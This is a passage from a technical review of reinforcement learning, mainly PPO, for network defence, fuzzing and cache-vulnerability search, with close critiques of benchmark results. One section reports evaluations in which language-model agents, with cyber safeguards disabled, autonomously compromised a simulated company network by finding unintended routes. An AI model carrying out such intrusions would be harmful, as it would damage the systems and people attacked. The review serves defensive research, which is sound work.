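On CAGE 2, a newly trained PPO attacker initially gained 39.52 over the attacker's existing strategy. After the defender was strengthened in this way, the new attacker did 12.50 worse than the existing strategy. The poster describes this as "red unable to win" and treats any gain of zero or less as the desired outcome. Miles also co-authored a longer study on the subject, *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025).

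True exploitability cannot be negative, because an attacker can always keep its existing strategy and gain zero. A result of −12.50 therefore means PPO failed to find a strategy as good as one the attacker already had. The defender may have become very hard to beat, or the attacker's training may have gone badly. The second explanation is plausible because PPO runs often end with quite different policies.

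With an approximate best response, the measured value is a lower limit on the true one, apart from errors in estimating the payoffs. A high value proves that the defender has a weakness, since an attacker has found it, but a low value shows only that one particular search found nothing. A low value is more convincing if the search used several algorithms, many seeds and plenty of training, and if the same search finds known weaknesses in other defenders. Starting the new attacker from the best existing strategy would also help, because the value would then start at zero rather than below it.

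Even an exact best response can use only the actions the simulator allows. An attacker in CAGE 2 chooses from a fixed list of actions on a network of 13 hosts, so a defender with zero exploitability there could still lose to an attack that the simulator cannot represent.

### Attackers that use language models

By late 2026, language-model agents could carry out attacks far beyond those in the defence benchmarks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The network's designers had not planted a way in, so the successful models had to find unintended routes.

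The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not directly show how a PPO defender would fare against such an attacker.

Language-model agents change what an "unseen attacker" might be. PoolFlip's unseen attackers had new timing, and the impact-focused attacker in CAGE 4 had new priorities, but both chose from actions the defenders had already encountered. A language-model agent can look for another route when one is blocked, and can use weaknesses that nobody has put into a simulator. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors also suggests that attackers could improve considerably while a trained defender is in service.

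Language models could be useful opponents for testing defenders, but training against them on a realistic network would be expensive. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, the 40,000 episodes that Le and Stadler used for one CAGE 2 training run would cost $2 million. Researchers could reduce the cost by having a language model design attack strategies that ordinary programs carry out in a fast simulator, although those attackers would still be limited to the simulator's actions.

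## Do learned policies work on other networks and on real machines?

Learned policies can defend networks they have not trained on if their design doesn't tie them to one list of hosts. There is less evidence from emulated machines, and it is less encouraging. In a test on 37 virtual machines with simulated users, the best PPO defender lost two to three times as many points as human operators. Against one of the two attackers, it lost twice as many points as a defender that did nothing.

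These results come from three kinds of test. The first changes the hosts and their connections but keeps the same simulator, with the same rules, alerts and actions. The second moves the policy to another simulator, which has its own format for observations and actions and its own rules for what an action does. The third runs the policy on emulated machines, where commands can fail and ordinary work can set off alerts that nobody programmed. Using a policy in a new environment without further training is called zero-shot transfer.

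### Why a policy may fit only one network

An ordinary policy network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. In CAGE 2, it receives four bits for each of 13 hosts and scores 145 actions. Adding a fourteenth host would require four more inputs and eleven more outputs, and the trained network has no weights for them. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), cyber-defence researchers have routinely used networks of this kind, including in the highest-scoring CAGE entries.

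The policy also depends on the order of the hosts. For example, if the seventh group of bits always describes a Linux server during training, the policy learns which decoy works there. If a Windows server later takes the seventh place, the policy will keep choosing the Linux decoy, which has no effect on Windows.

CAGE 4 accommodates networks of different sizes by reserving slots for 16 hosts in each zone of its observations, and the simulator treats actions on missing hosts as invalid. But an ordinary policy still has to learn separately what to do for each slot, and it cannot handle a seventeenth host in any zone.

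A graph-based policy avoids both problems by applying the same small neural network to every host, as KEEP does. An entity-based policy extends this idea to user accounts, connections and alerts. Its input is a database of these entities and the machines, including the relations between them. The input includes each entry's type but not its name, so the policy can't distinguish two servers unless their connections or alerts differ. Adding a machine to the network adds entries to the database and gives the policy more possible actions.

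### Swapped hosts in CAGE 2

In 2022, Apple's *Beyond CAGE* measured the problem by running its six PPO agents, without retraining, on three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network. One version swapped four user machines, which changed their operating systems and the attacker's route. Another swapped two enterprise servers. The third kept every machine in place but gave the attacker more routes from the user machines to the servers. The table shows total scores for three of the agents, calculated as in the competition.

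| Agent | Standard network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | More routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ensembles | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Single tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Hierarchical PPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The paper gives a total of −166.2 for the ensemble with swapped user machines, but its six averages add up to −140.9. The printed total matches another agent's, so it is probably a copying error.

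A simple rule, which only restores hosts, scored within a few percent of its usual result on all three versions of the network, so the swaps did not make the network harder to defend. The agents' extra losses therefore came from what they had learned about particular machines. The ensemble was the best of the six on the standard network but did worse than the single tuned policy on both swapped networks.

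The Apple team considered the version with more routes the most realistic, because an organisation usually knows what its machines run but may not know every path between them. That version lowered the agents' scores the least, and two of the six agents scored about the same as before.

### Graph-based defenders on unfamiliar networks

King and colleagues later renumbered every host in CAGE 2 and compared two kinds of PPO agent, both with graph layers. One kind joined the hosts' descriptions into a single fixed list before choosing an action. Its score fell from −57.30 to −1,950.72, almost as bad as random actions. The other kind scored each host separately, as KEEP does, and its results changed by less than 2%.

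So a policy with graph layers transfers only if it also treats hosts alike when it chooses an action. On the standard CAGE 2 network, the better of the two host-by-host agents scored only about three points below the agent with the fixed list.

Renumbering the hosts is an easy test for the host-by-host design because its calculations do not depend on their order. King and colleagues ran a harder test in Yawning Titan, training each agent for 5 million steps on one random network and then testing it on 50 new networks of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a node.

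| Agent | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent with a fixed list of inputs | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph layers, then a fixed list | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Each host scored separately | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Same, with a summary of the whole network | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Earlier graph agent trained with DQN | 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The near-perfect result on 40 nodes is impressive for a policy trained on a single network. Oddly, the same design did worse on 20 nodes. King and colleagues suggest that larger networks give the agent more varied experience, which forces it to learn a more general policy. PPO results can also vary widely between training runs, which might explain part of the pattern.

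The 40-node policy with a summary of the whole network remained nearly perfect on networks of up to 50 nodes, but its score fell faster on larger networks than the simpler version's. In CAGE 2, adding one host slightly lowered both versions' scores, and adding eight user machines made both perform much worse.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* presents TERLA (Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents), whose graph layers compress the observation into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network. A PPO policy then picks one of five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A fixed rule uses the alerts to find that host, so the policy never has to choose from a list of machines.

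A single TERLA policy defended all five parts of the CAGE 4 network and averaged a score of −2,048. Five separately trained TERLA policies averaged −2,773, and ordinary PPO averaged −2,825. The shared policy may have done better because it learned from all five parts at once. But it had trained on every part it later defended, so the test doesn't show how it would do on a network of an unfamiliar size.

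All these scores are also far worse than KEEP's −193.68. TERLA cannot block traffic between zones, and its evaluation always used the most probable action, which nearly tripled KEEP's loss when Rice and colleagues tried it. TERLA acted in 6 to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO.

CAGE 4 generates a new network layout for every episode, so KEEP's score is evidence that it can handle unfamiliar layouts. But those layouts all come from the same generator, with the same zones and ranges of hosts. A company's network could differ in ways that no CAGE 4 episode covers.

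### From one simulator to another

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved PPO policies for simulated attackers from CyberWheel to NetSecGame without retraining them. The two simulators describe networks differently, so they had to translate between them. They compared hand-built features alone with hand-built features plus a learned alignment, using three seeds and 500 episodes per seed.

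| Translation | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-built features | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-built features and learned alignment | 60.5% | 45.2% |

A random policy won 0.2% of the time in NetSecGame, so some skill transferred. The gap between the two simulators narrowed with learned alignment because the policy became much worse in CyberWheel, although Saika and colleagues emphasise the reduction itself, from 51.7 points to 15.3. The policy's win rate in NetSecGame did not improve, and the 2.2-point difference there is too small to show that either method is better.

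On CyberBattleSim, whose format is less like CyberWheel's, the policy won all 20 episodes with the learned alignment and none without it. Twenty wins out of 20 are still consistent with a true win rate of 85%. The episodes all used one chain-shaped network, and the win rate might be very different on others.

Saika and colleagues also compared the transferred policies with one made for NASim's emulator. The transferred policies' mix of action types was similar to the emulator policy's, and closer to it than the original CyberWheel policy's mix was. This does not show that the actions succeeded, and the researchers left full tests on emulated machines to future work.

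### Early transfer to emulated machines

CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, originally came with an emulator so that researchers could test trained agents on virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the original 2021 CybORG report, in which policies trained in simulation had a 66% success rate in the matching emulator. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) also puts the failure rate at about a third, and adds that the network had only three hosts.

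That failure rate is high for such a small network, especially since the same team designed the simulator and the emulator to match. But it is weak evidence about PPO defenders, because the early CybORG experiments used a variant of DQN on simplified capture-the-flag tasks, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026).

### Two hours on 37 virtual machines

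*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The team used Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range (a facility for practising attack and defence on emulated networks). Their network had 37 virtual machines running Windows or Linux, and belonged to a fictional organisation that used it to track maintenance, spare parts and salaries.

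An automated attack tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours per episode. Its "guided" strategy kept to the machines on the fastest route to the payroll server, while its "exploratory" strategy chose targets more randomly and took over more machines. In some episodes, simulated users sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines.

Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new alerts from real monitoring software. It could then power off a machine, block the machine's traffic to and from other parts of the network, or wait. It could not reverse a shutdown or a block.

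The learned defenders were entity-based. For details of their training, the cyber-range study refers to an earlier paper by Nyberg and colleagues. That paper, *The MAL Simulator*, names the algorithm as PPO. Training took 2 million steps in a simulator, on 30 models that each contained only some of the network's hosts. The attacker's starting point and search strategy varied between episodes. One defender trained with perfect alerts, and another with noisy alerts, where each possible sign of an attack had a 1% chance per step of appearing falsely and each real sign had a 1% chance of going missing.

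For comparison, the researchers tested a defender that did nothing and a simple rule that acted against every machine with an alert. They ran 134 episodes, or about 30 for each automated defender. Five people experienced in analysing logs also did the task, using the monitoring software's dashboard and a web form with the same two actions.

The table shows the average results with simulated users present. "Intrusion" counts the points lost to the attacker, and "disruption" counts those lost to the defender's own actions.

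| Defender | Attacker | Intrusion | Disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Exploratory | −10,875 | 0 | −10,875 |
| Simple rule | Exploratory | −2,050 | −10,107 | −12,157 |
| PPO, perfect alerts in training | Exploratory | −1,815 | −12,456 | −14,270 |
| PPO, noise in training | Exploratory | −3,032 | −5,565 | −8,597 |
| People | Exploratory | −1,806 | −1,069 | −2,875 |
| Does nothing | Guided | −2,883 | 0 | −2,883 |
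| Simple rule | Guided | −1,479 | −8,046 | −9,525 |
| PPO, perfect alerts in training | Guided | −1,435 | −11,770 | −13,205 |
| PPO, noise in training | Guided | −1,655 | −4,157 | −5,812 |
| People | Guided | −2,141 | −815 | −2,956 |

The PPO defender trained with noise beat the simple rule against both attackers. The one trained with perfect alerts did worse than the rule against both attackers, and also in the two settings without users. The study's abstract says that the reinforcement learning agents in general beat the rule, but only the noise-trained agent did.

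The comparison with doing nothing is less favourable. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender, with or without users. Against the exploratory attacker with users present, the noise-trained agent lost about 2,300 fewer points than doing nothing. Its scores had a standard deviation of 4,745 points, so if each setting had seven or eight episodes, the standard error would be about 1,700 points and luck could explain the lead. The agent had a similar lead without users (−7,779 compared with −11,020), which makes a real advantage more likely.

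People did far better overall than the learned defenders. Even the worst human score, −3,497, was better than any learned defender's average with users present. But the three participants who faced the guided attacker scored slightly worse on average than doing nothing, and only one of them did better than that baseline. Five people are too few for a precise comparison.

The researchers also removed a few machines at random before each episode, which had no significant effect on any defender. This was a mild test of a changing network because they chose from only three machines, none of which the guided attacker targeted. Moving from partial models to the full network was a harder test of the entity-based design, and the policies at least ran there without retraining.

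### False alerts

The learned defenders struggled most to tell attacks from ordinary activity. They kept intrusion losses fairly low, often lower than people did, but disrupted the network much more. The researchers estimated false alerts by running the network without an attacker. The chance of a given sign of an attack appearing in each step averaged 1.7% when the network had no users and 3.3% when it did.

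The simulated networks had about 260 observable signs on average, so the 1% rate in training produced about three false signs per step, and a rate of 3.3% would produce almost nine. When users joined the guided-attacker episodes, the noise-trained agent's loss rose by about 80%, and the losses of the simple rule and the other PPO agent roughly doubled.

Real false alerts also have patterns that the simulated noise lacked. In training, every false alert was equally likely. On the cyber range, false alerts were more common on office machines, and some types occurred much more often than others. Training with realistic patterns might therefore help more than raising the noise level, because the policy could learn to ignore the usual background activity, as an experienced analyst might.

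The simulator was better at predicting how the active defenders would rank on the cyber range than whether they would beat doing nothing. With 1% noise, the noise-trained agent scored best in simulation (−60,355), followed by the simple rule (−61,653) and the other PPO agent (−62,453), the same order as on the range. But doing nothing scored worst in simulation (−81,336), while on the range it was the best automated choice against the guided attacker.

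### What the cost function rewards

Inaction did well partly because of how the study counted losses. An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The defender loses the sum of a machine's confidentiality and integrity ratings for every step an intruder is on it. The defender also loses the availability rating for powering the machine off, or half that rating for blocking its traffic.

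An office machine is rated 2, 5 and 5, so the defender loses 7 points per step while an intruder is on it, 5 if it is powered off and 2.5 if it is blocked. For a file server, rated 2, 2 and 4, an intruder and a shutdown are equally bad, so shutting it down makes sense only if that stops the attacker from reaching other machines.

Mistakes lose many points because their effects last. A defender that powers off a healthy office machine half an hour into an episode loses 5 points in each of the remaining 180 steps, or 900 in total. The human operators lost an average of 815 to 1,069 points to disruption over a whole episode, so they can have made only very few early shutdowns.

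A different organisation might weigh intrusion more heavily. Based on the averages in the table, the noise-trained agent would match inaction against the guided attacker if intrusion counted about 3.4 times as much with users present, or about 25% more without them. Against the exploratory attacker with users, the agent would remain ahead of inaction on average even if intrusion counted a quarter less. Whether to use such a defender therefore depends on how far an attack is likely to spread and how much ordinary activity looks like an attack.

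The limited choice of actions also favours inaction, because the defender cannot undo a block after a false alarm. If it could, it would lose much less by acting early.

### Problems that a simulator would hide

Nyberg and colleagues also list mishaps, several of which broke assumptions common in simulators. Commands to power off or block machines sometimes failed because the monitoring software's queues were full, but the defender treated them as successful. An early version of the blocking action also cut off the machine's alerts, so the defender could no longer observe it. Simulated users turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability.

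Some faults remained in the final results. The machine where the attacker started had been left without monitoring software by mistake, so the defenders could not see or remove the intruder there. One type of alert, for connections to other parts of the network, never reached the defenders.

In one batch of experiments, Lore malfunctioned and barely attacked. The researchers at first credited the defenders with stopping it, and noticed the fault only when a defender that did nothing also scored well. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to check that Lore worked.

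### Training without a simulator

Training on emulated machines avoids the mismatch with a simulator, but it is slow. Nyberg and colleagues list earlier studies that trained PPO this way, all on networks of fewer than ten hosts. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes a compromise called CyGIL, which automatically generates a fast simulator from data it collects on an emulated network. Agents train in that simulator, then return to the emulated network for further training or testing.

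Du and Kiekintveld's FOE-Dreamer, which does not use PPO, learns its own substitute for a simulator. This world model is a neural network that predicts what the defender will observe next and what reward it will receive. Training repeats four steps.

1. The current policy defends eight copies of the emulated network for one episode each.
2. The world model learns from the stored observations, actions and rewards.
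3. The policy practises on sequences of events that the world model generates.
4. The program improves the policy using the predicted rewards, without touching the emulated network.

The world model is designed to separate changes that the defender causes from those that users cause. Another part of the system infers the type of attacker from recent alerts so that the policy can adapt. Both parts address the problem the KTH defenders had, which is that a user's login and an intruder's can produce the same alert.

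The test network had eight hosts with real services and known vulnerabilities, plus simulated users. The defender could isolate or reboot a host, increase its logging, place a decoy, or wait. It acted every five seconds, so an episode of 100 steps took about eight minutes. Three days of training on eight copies of the network allowed at most about 415,000 steps. A typical MiniCAGE run has 2.5 million steps, which would take at least 18 days at this pace.

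Du and Kiekintveld compared their system with Rainbow and IQN, two algorithms based on DQN, using five seeds each. Of the two scripted attackers, the cautious one withdrew when it suspected a decoy, and the bold one usually continued.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| World model alone, without the two added parts | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
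| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow after the same three days. But unlike the other methods, it received the attacker's true actions during training, as labels for the part that infers the attacker's type. Even without these labels, the plain world model averaged better than Rainbow, so practising in a learned model probably helped by itself. The evaluation did not include PPO.

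The emulated network also exposed the policy to details that a simulator might omit, such as how long actions take. Isolating a host took less than a second, while rebooting one took two to six seconds, and the policy learned to isolate when the two were otherwise equally useful. But Du and Kiekintveld tested it only on the network and the two attackers from training, so whether it would work on other networks or against other attackers is unknown.

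### Use on production networks

None of these studies reports running a learned response policy on a production network with real users and real attackers. Du and Kiekintveld say they test FOE-Dreamer on an "operational network", but they define the term as an emulated network and leave production use to future work. An organisation could be running such a policy without having published anything about it.

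Nyberg and colleagues consider their approach far from practical for a real organisation because it is so sensitive to false alerts, and they warn that an automated defender could itself become a target. TERLA's developers recommend starting with an emulated network and a real intrusion detection system, with the agent only advising a human operator. A mistaken recommendation to shut down a server would then take up some of the operator's time, but it would interrupt people's work only if the operator followed it.

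## What has PPO contributed to finding vulnerabilities?

PPO has helped find real software bugs. The clearest case is CovRL-Fuzz, a 2024 testing tool that found 48 bugs in JavaScript engines, 39 of them previously unknown. But most learning-based bug-finding tools use other algorithms. CovRL-Fuzz's results also depended on its reward, and it did much worse with two simpler ones.

### Bug finding as a learning problem

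Fuzzing tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and security bugs. A common kind of fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs. It picks one, changes it at random, runs the program on it and records which parts of the code ran. If the changed input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. The amount of code reached so far is called coverage, and it matters because an input cannot trigger a bug in code it never reaches.

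A learning algorithm can take over any of a fuzzer's random choices. The observation might be the current input and the code it reaches, and the action might be which input to pick, where to change it, or how to change it. The reward is usually new coverage, sometimes with a bonus for a crash.

A reward for new code coverage runs out, unlike a network defender's reward. An input that reaches 40 new branches of a program might earn 40 points the first time and nothing the second. In CAGE 2, the defender loses as many points for disruption of the critical server in the last training episode as in the first. Foley, Maffeis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clutch Control* that fuzzers often find most of their coverage early. A simple coverage reward therefore shrinks as training goes on, whatever the agent has learned.

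A fuzzer also needs to trigger a given bug only once. Developers can then confirm the bug by rerunning the crashing input, even if the policy that produced it is unreliable, so differences between training runs matter less than they do in network defence. The fuzzer usually runs the real program, so its results do not depend on a simulator's accuracy.

### Where researchers use PPO

*Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 2019 to 2026, 15 of them about fuzzing.

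| Algorithm | Studies | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and its variants | 8 | Choosing how to change an input or which path to explore |
| Bandit algorithms | About 6 | Choosing which input or type of change to try next |
| PPO | 3 | Planning changes to inputs, writing software tests |
| Other policy-gradient methods | 3 | Labelling vulnerable code |

One study used both DQN and PPO, and two fit none of these groups. The review emphasises C and C++ programs and leaves out CovRL-Fuzz, so its counts are only a rough guide to the field.

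DQN suits much of this work because fuzzers often choose from a short, fixed list of changes. In one early project, a DQN fuzzer found bugs about 30% faster than random choice did. A bandit algorithm is even simpler because it doesn't model how a choice affects later situations. It estimates how well each option has worked and sometimes tries one whose value is uncertain.

Researchers tend to choose PPO when the reward combines more information. One of the three PPO studies used it to plan changes to inputs for embedded devices. Another used it to train a language model to write unit tests (short programs that check one piece of software). The reward came from automatic measures of test quality, and the study reported improvements of up to 23%.

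Caro Vásquez and colleagues argue that full reinforcement learning is worthwhile only when decisions come in sequence, each decision affects the next situation, and the reward arrives late. Some published methods do not meet these conditions, and CovRL-Fuzz, the most successful PPO example, is a borderline case.

### How CovRL-Fuzz works

CovRL-Fuzz tests JavaScript engines, the programs that run JavaScript in web browsers and elsewhere. An engine rejects code with syntax errors before most of the engine itself has run, so changing inputs at random wastes most tests. *CovRL* (Eom, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) found that 79% to 89% of randomly changed inputs caused an error, depending on the engine.

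A language model trained on program code can make more sensible changes than random ones. The fuzzer hides part of an input, and the model fills the gap with code that fits. Eom and colleagues tried four versions of this idea on four engines, using existing models without further training. The models caused fewer errors than random changes in 12 of the 16 combinations, but reached less code in five. The largest loss was 16.5%, on V8, the engine in Google Chrome. Eom and colleagues suggest that the models tend to produce common code, which makes their inputs less varied.

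This problem is less general than their introduction implies. CodeT5+, the small model they later trained, reached more code than random changes did on three of the four engines even before that training. It reached less code only on JerryScript, a much smaller engine than V8.

CovRL-Fuzz continues to train the model while fuzzing, in a repeating cycle.

1. The model fills gaps in existing inputs to make new ones.
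2. The engine runs each new input, and the fuzzer records any error and the code reached.
3. An input that reached new code joins the pool and receives a reward. The reward is −1 if its grammar is wrong, −0.5 if it fails for another reason, such as using an undefined variable, and between 0 and 1 if it runs properly.
4. The program trains the model on these inputs and rewards, and the next cycle starts with the updated model.

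The positive rewards depend on how rarely earlier inputs reached the same code. Leaving out a constant, the weight of each location in the code is

log( N / (1 + number of earlier inputs that reached it) )

where N is the number of distinct locations reached so far. Suppose N is 1,000. A location that nine earlier inputs reached has a weight of log(100), or 4.6, while one that 499 reached has a weight of log(2), or 0.7. The program adds up the weights of all the locations an input reaches and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. An input therefore gains little by running the same popular code again.

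Eom and colleagues treat filling gaps as a bandit problem, since each gap the model fills receives one reward and the training does not follow its effects on later inputs. This means they do not need PPO's tools for long episodes, such as discounting. Their published objective also differs from standard PPO in that it multiplies the reward by the logarithm of the probability ratio and does not clip the ratio, although their code may clip it.

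### What CovRL-Fuzz found

Eom and colleagues compared CovRL-Fuzz with five other fuzzers. They ran each one for 24 hours on every engine and repeated the test five times. The next table gives the average coverage, measured in edges (jumps from one block of code to another). CovRL-Fuzz's 24 hours included training, which took about ten minutes in every two and a half hours.

| Engine | CovRL-Fuzz | Best other fuzzer | Lead |
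|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 78,729 | 46,522 | 69% |
| JavaScriptCore | 64,738 | 56,861 | 14% |
| ChakraCore | 111,498 | 103,589 | 8% |
| JerryScript | 23,246 | 17,152 | 36% |

CovRL-Fuzz's lead on V8 is probably overstated. Token-Level AFL, a fuzzer that swaps words and symbols at random, reached 42,303 edges on V8 in this test. In a separate experiment, it reached 53,936 in five hours with a third of the processor cores. Against that figure, the lead would be 46%.

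CovRL-Fuzz also found 13 distinct bugs in the comparison, while no other fuzzer found more than four. Coverage is only a stand-in for finding bugs, as the other fuzzers' results show. Montage, an older fuzzer based on a language model, had the second-highest coverage on JavaScriptCore and ChakraCore but found no bugs. Token-Level AFL covered less code on both engines but found four bugs across the comparison.

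The 48 bugs come from a longer test that fuzzed each of eight engines for a week. Eleven received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. According to Eom and colleagues' list, none of the 39 new bugs was in V8 or in JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari, and 26 were in two less prominent engines, JerryScript and escargot. Half of the 48 involved running out of memory or "undefined behaviour", a category that includes failed internal checks. Some of these may be less serious than the memory-corruption bugs on the list.

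### Did the gains come from PPO?

Eom and colleagues tested which parts of the tool mattered by changing only how it altered inputs. They ran each version five times per engine, for five hours each time. The table shows how much more code each version reached than random changes did. All versions used CodeT5+.

| Training | V8 | JavaScriptCore | ChakraCore | JerryScript | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
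| No further training | 4.9% | 13.1% | 3.7% | −4.9% | 4.2% |
| Supervised training on JavaScript | 14.9% | 17.3% | 13.8% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| PPO, 1 point for reaching any new code | 7.0% | 31.0% | 12.4% | 25.9% | 19.1% |
| PPO, reward for the share of known code reached | 13.7% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| PPO, reward weighted towards rarely reached code | 38.3% | 55.7% | 17.2% | 34.2% | 36.4% |

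Supervised training, in which the model practises filling gaps in ordinary JavaScript files, provided about half of the final gain. PPO with either of the simpler rewards did no better on average, despite feedback from the engine. PPO with the weighted reward roughly doubled the gain from supervised training.

CovRL-Fuzz's advantage over the supervised version also varied by engine. It reached 33% more code on JavaScriptCore and 20% more on V8, but only 6% more on JerryScript and 3% more on ChakraCore. The comparison slightly favours the supervised version, because its training time did not count towards the five hours.

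PPO training on each batch of data three times instead of once reduced the share of faulty inputs on V8 from 61.5% to 56.9%, but it also reduced coverage by about 7%. Eom and colleagues attribute the drop in coverage to overfitting, which made the inputs less varied. A fuzzer needs some odd inputs, so a policy that makes fewer mistakes can be worse at fuzzing.

The ablations vary the reward but not the algorithm, so a basic policy gradient might have done as well with the same weighted reward, especially since each decision is independent of the others. The experiments also measure coverage and errors but not the number of bugs found, so it is unclear how many of the 48 bugs the supervised version would have found.

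Foley and colleagues chose a bandit for a different decision in the same kind of fuzzing. Their system, CLUTCH, learns where to change a JavaScript input, while an existing fuzzer selects the changes. A neural network scores every possible location, and the network's uncertainty determines how much CLUTCH explores. The reward combines validity, complexity and coverage. Every valid input earns at least 1 point and every invalid one loses 1, which keeps the reward from shrinking as new coverage runs out.

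CLUTCH was added to three fuzzers, and each was tested on V8, JavaScriptCore and SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox. On average, CLUTCH increased the share of valid inputs by 20.3% and the number of branches covered per input by 8.9%. The share of valid inputs rose in all nine combinations of fuzzer and engine. Branches covered per input rose in six, but only two of those six increases meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

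Total coverage after 24 hours rose by only 2.3% on average, because the fuzzers spent time choosing locations and so ran fewer inputs. A random fuzzer can make up for poor choices by running more inputs, so a learned one helps only if its better choices outweigh the lost speed. CovRL-Fuzz appears to have achieved a larger net gain, but Foley and colleagues did not compare the two tools. The two evaluations also used different baseline fuzzers, so the percentages don't show whether PPO or a bandit is better.

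### Learned tests for websites

McFadden and colleagues retrained two tools that look for flaws in websites, training each version 20 times. Link uses an actor-critic method to look for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser. SQIRL uses DQN to look for SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's input alter a database query. The experiments therefore test how researchers set up the learning problem and provide little evidence about PPO itself.

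Link's original observation used the same number for several kinds of input, so it did not show which kind the agent had just tried. McFadden and colleagues gave each kind its own number, which increased the observation from 47 values to 53.

| Link's observation | Flaws found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | 59.4% to 90.9% |
| Separate values | 85.3% | 76.7% to 94.0% |

The intervals overlap widely, and the difference is only a little more than one standard error, so it could be due to chance. The clearer observation may also make results more consistent. Its narrower interval reflects results that varied only about half as much between runs, perhaps because fewer runs went badly wrong.

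The SQIRL experiment tested whether success on easy flaws carries over to harder ones. Many websites sanitise input by removing or altering characters that could be dangerous. One group of agents trained on flaws with and without this protection, and another trained only on unprotected flaws.

| Training | Unprotected flaws found | Flaws behind sanitising found |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 88.5% | 41.1% |
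| Unprotected only | 88.7% | 29.8% |

A test on unprotected flaws alone would have made the two groups of agents look equally good. Agents trained on both kinds of flaw did better on the harder ones, but still missed more than half of them. The test set contained only ten examples, so the rates could be quite different on other websites.

### Weaknesses in processor caches

A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor. When two programs share one, tiny delays can reveal to one program which parts of memory the other has used, and sometimes a secret such as an encryption key. Experts have usually looked for these weaknesses by hand. *AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to automate the search on simulated caches and real processors.

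AutoCAT turns the search into a guessing game. The agent gains points for guessing a secret correctly and loses points for each wrong guess and each step. It learns from the results of its actions, so it does not need to know the processor's design, which manufacturers often keep confidential. Luo and colleagues want chip designers to use AutoCAT to test new caches and defences. They note that it cannot prove a defence secure, so a search that finds no attack gives only limited reassurance.

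In *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions*, Nakanishi and Akiyama (2025) studied how efficiently AutoCAT trains with PPO. A run took more than two hours on their server and produced only one result. Repeated runs on the same cache sometimes found fundamentally different weaknesses. This variation, which makes PPO defenders hard to reproduce, is useful here because each run may reveal a new weakness.

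Between 16% and 43% of the agent's actions left the cache's state unchanged, depending on the cache. Nakanishi and Akiyama called these actions useless and added a small penalty for them. Across 17 simulated cache designs, with ten runs each, the penalty shortened training by up to 28%, but by only 4.84% on average.

They report that training took 57% longer on one design, though their table lists that design as never reaching the required accuracy. They suggest that some of the penalised actions were useful because they confirmed the cache's state. The same penalty in CAGE 2 would discourage a defender from using Analyse.

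*MACTA* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train a detector as well as an attacker, alternating between the two on a simulated cache. As in PSRO, each side practised against a mixture of the other's earlier policies, but MACTA picked among them with equal probability, so it did not have to calculate a payoff table or an equilibrium.

In 97.8% of episodes, the detector caught a known, human-designed attack that it had not seen in training. This is good evidence of generalisation, but it covers only one attack. The detector was less effective against attackers that learned to adapt, reducing their successful attacks per episode by an average of 20%. The trained attackers also evaded Cyclone, an existing detector they had not trained against, more than 99% of the time.

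Detection would be harder on real computers. Each simulated episode contained either an attacker and its victim or two harmless programs, and Cui and colleagues left mixtures of attacks and harmless programs for future work. The detector could also observe every program's use of the cache, which would require hardware changes on a real processor.

### Training language models to spot vulnerable code

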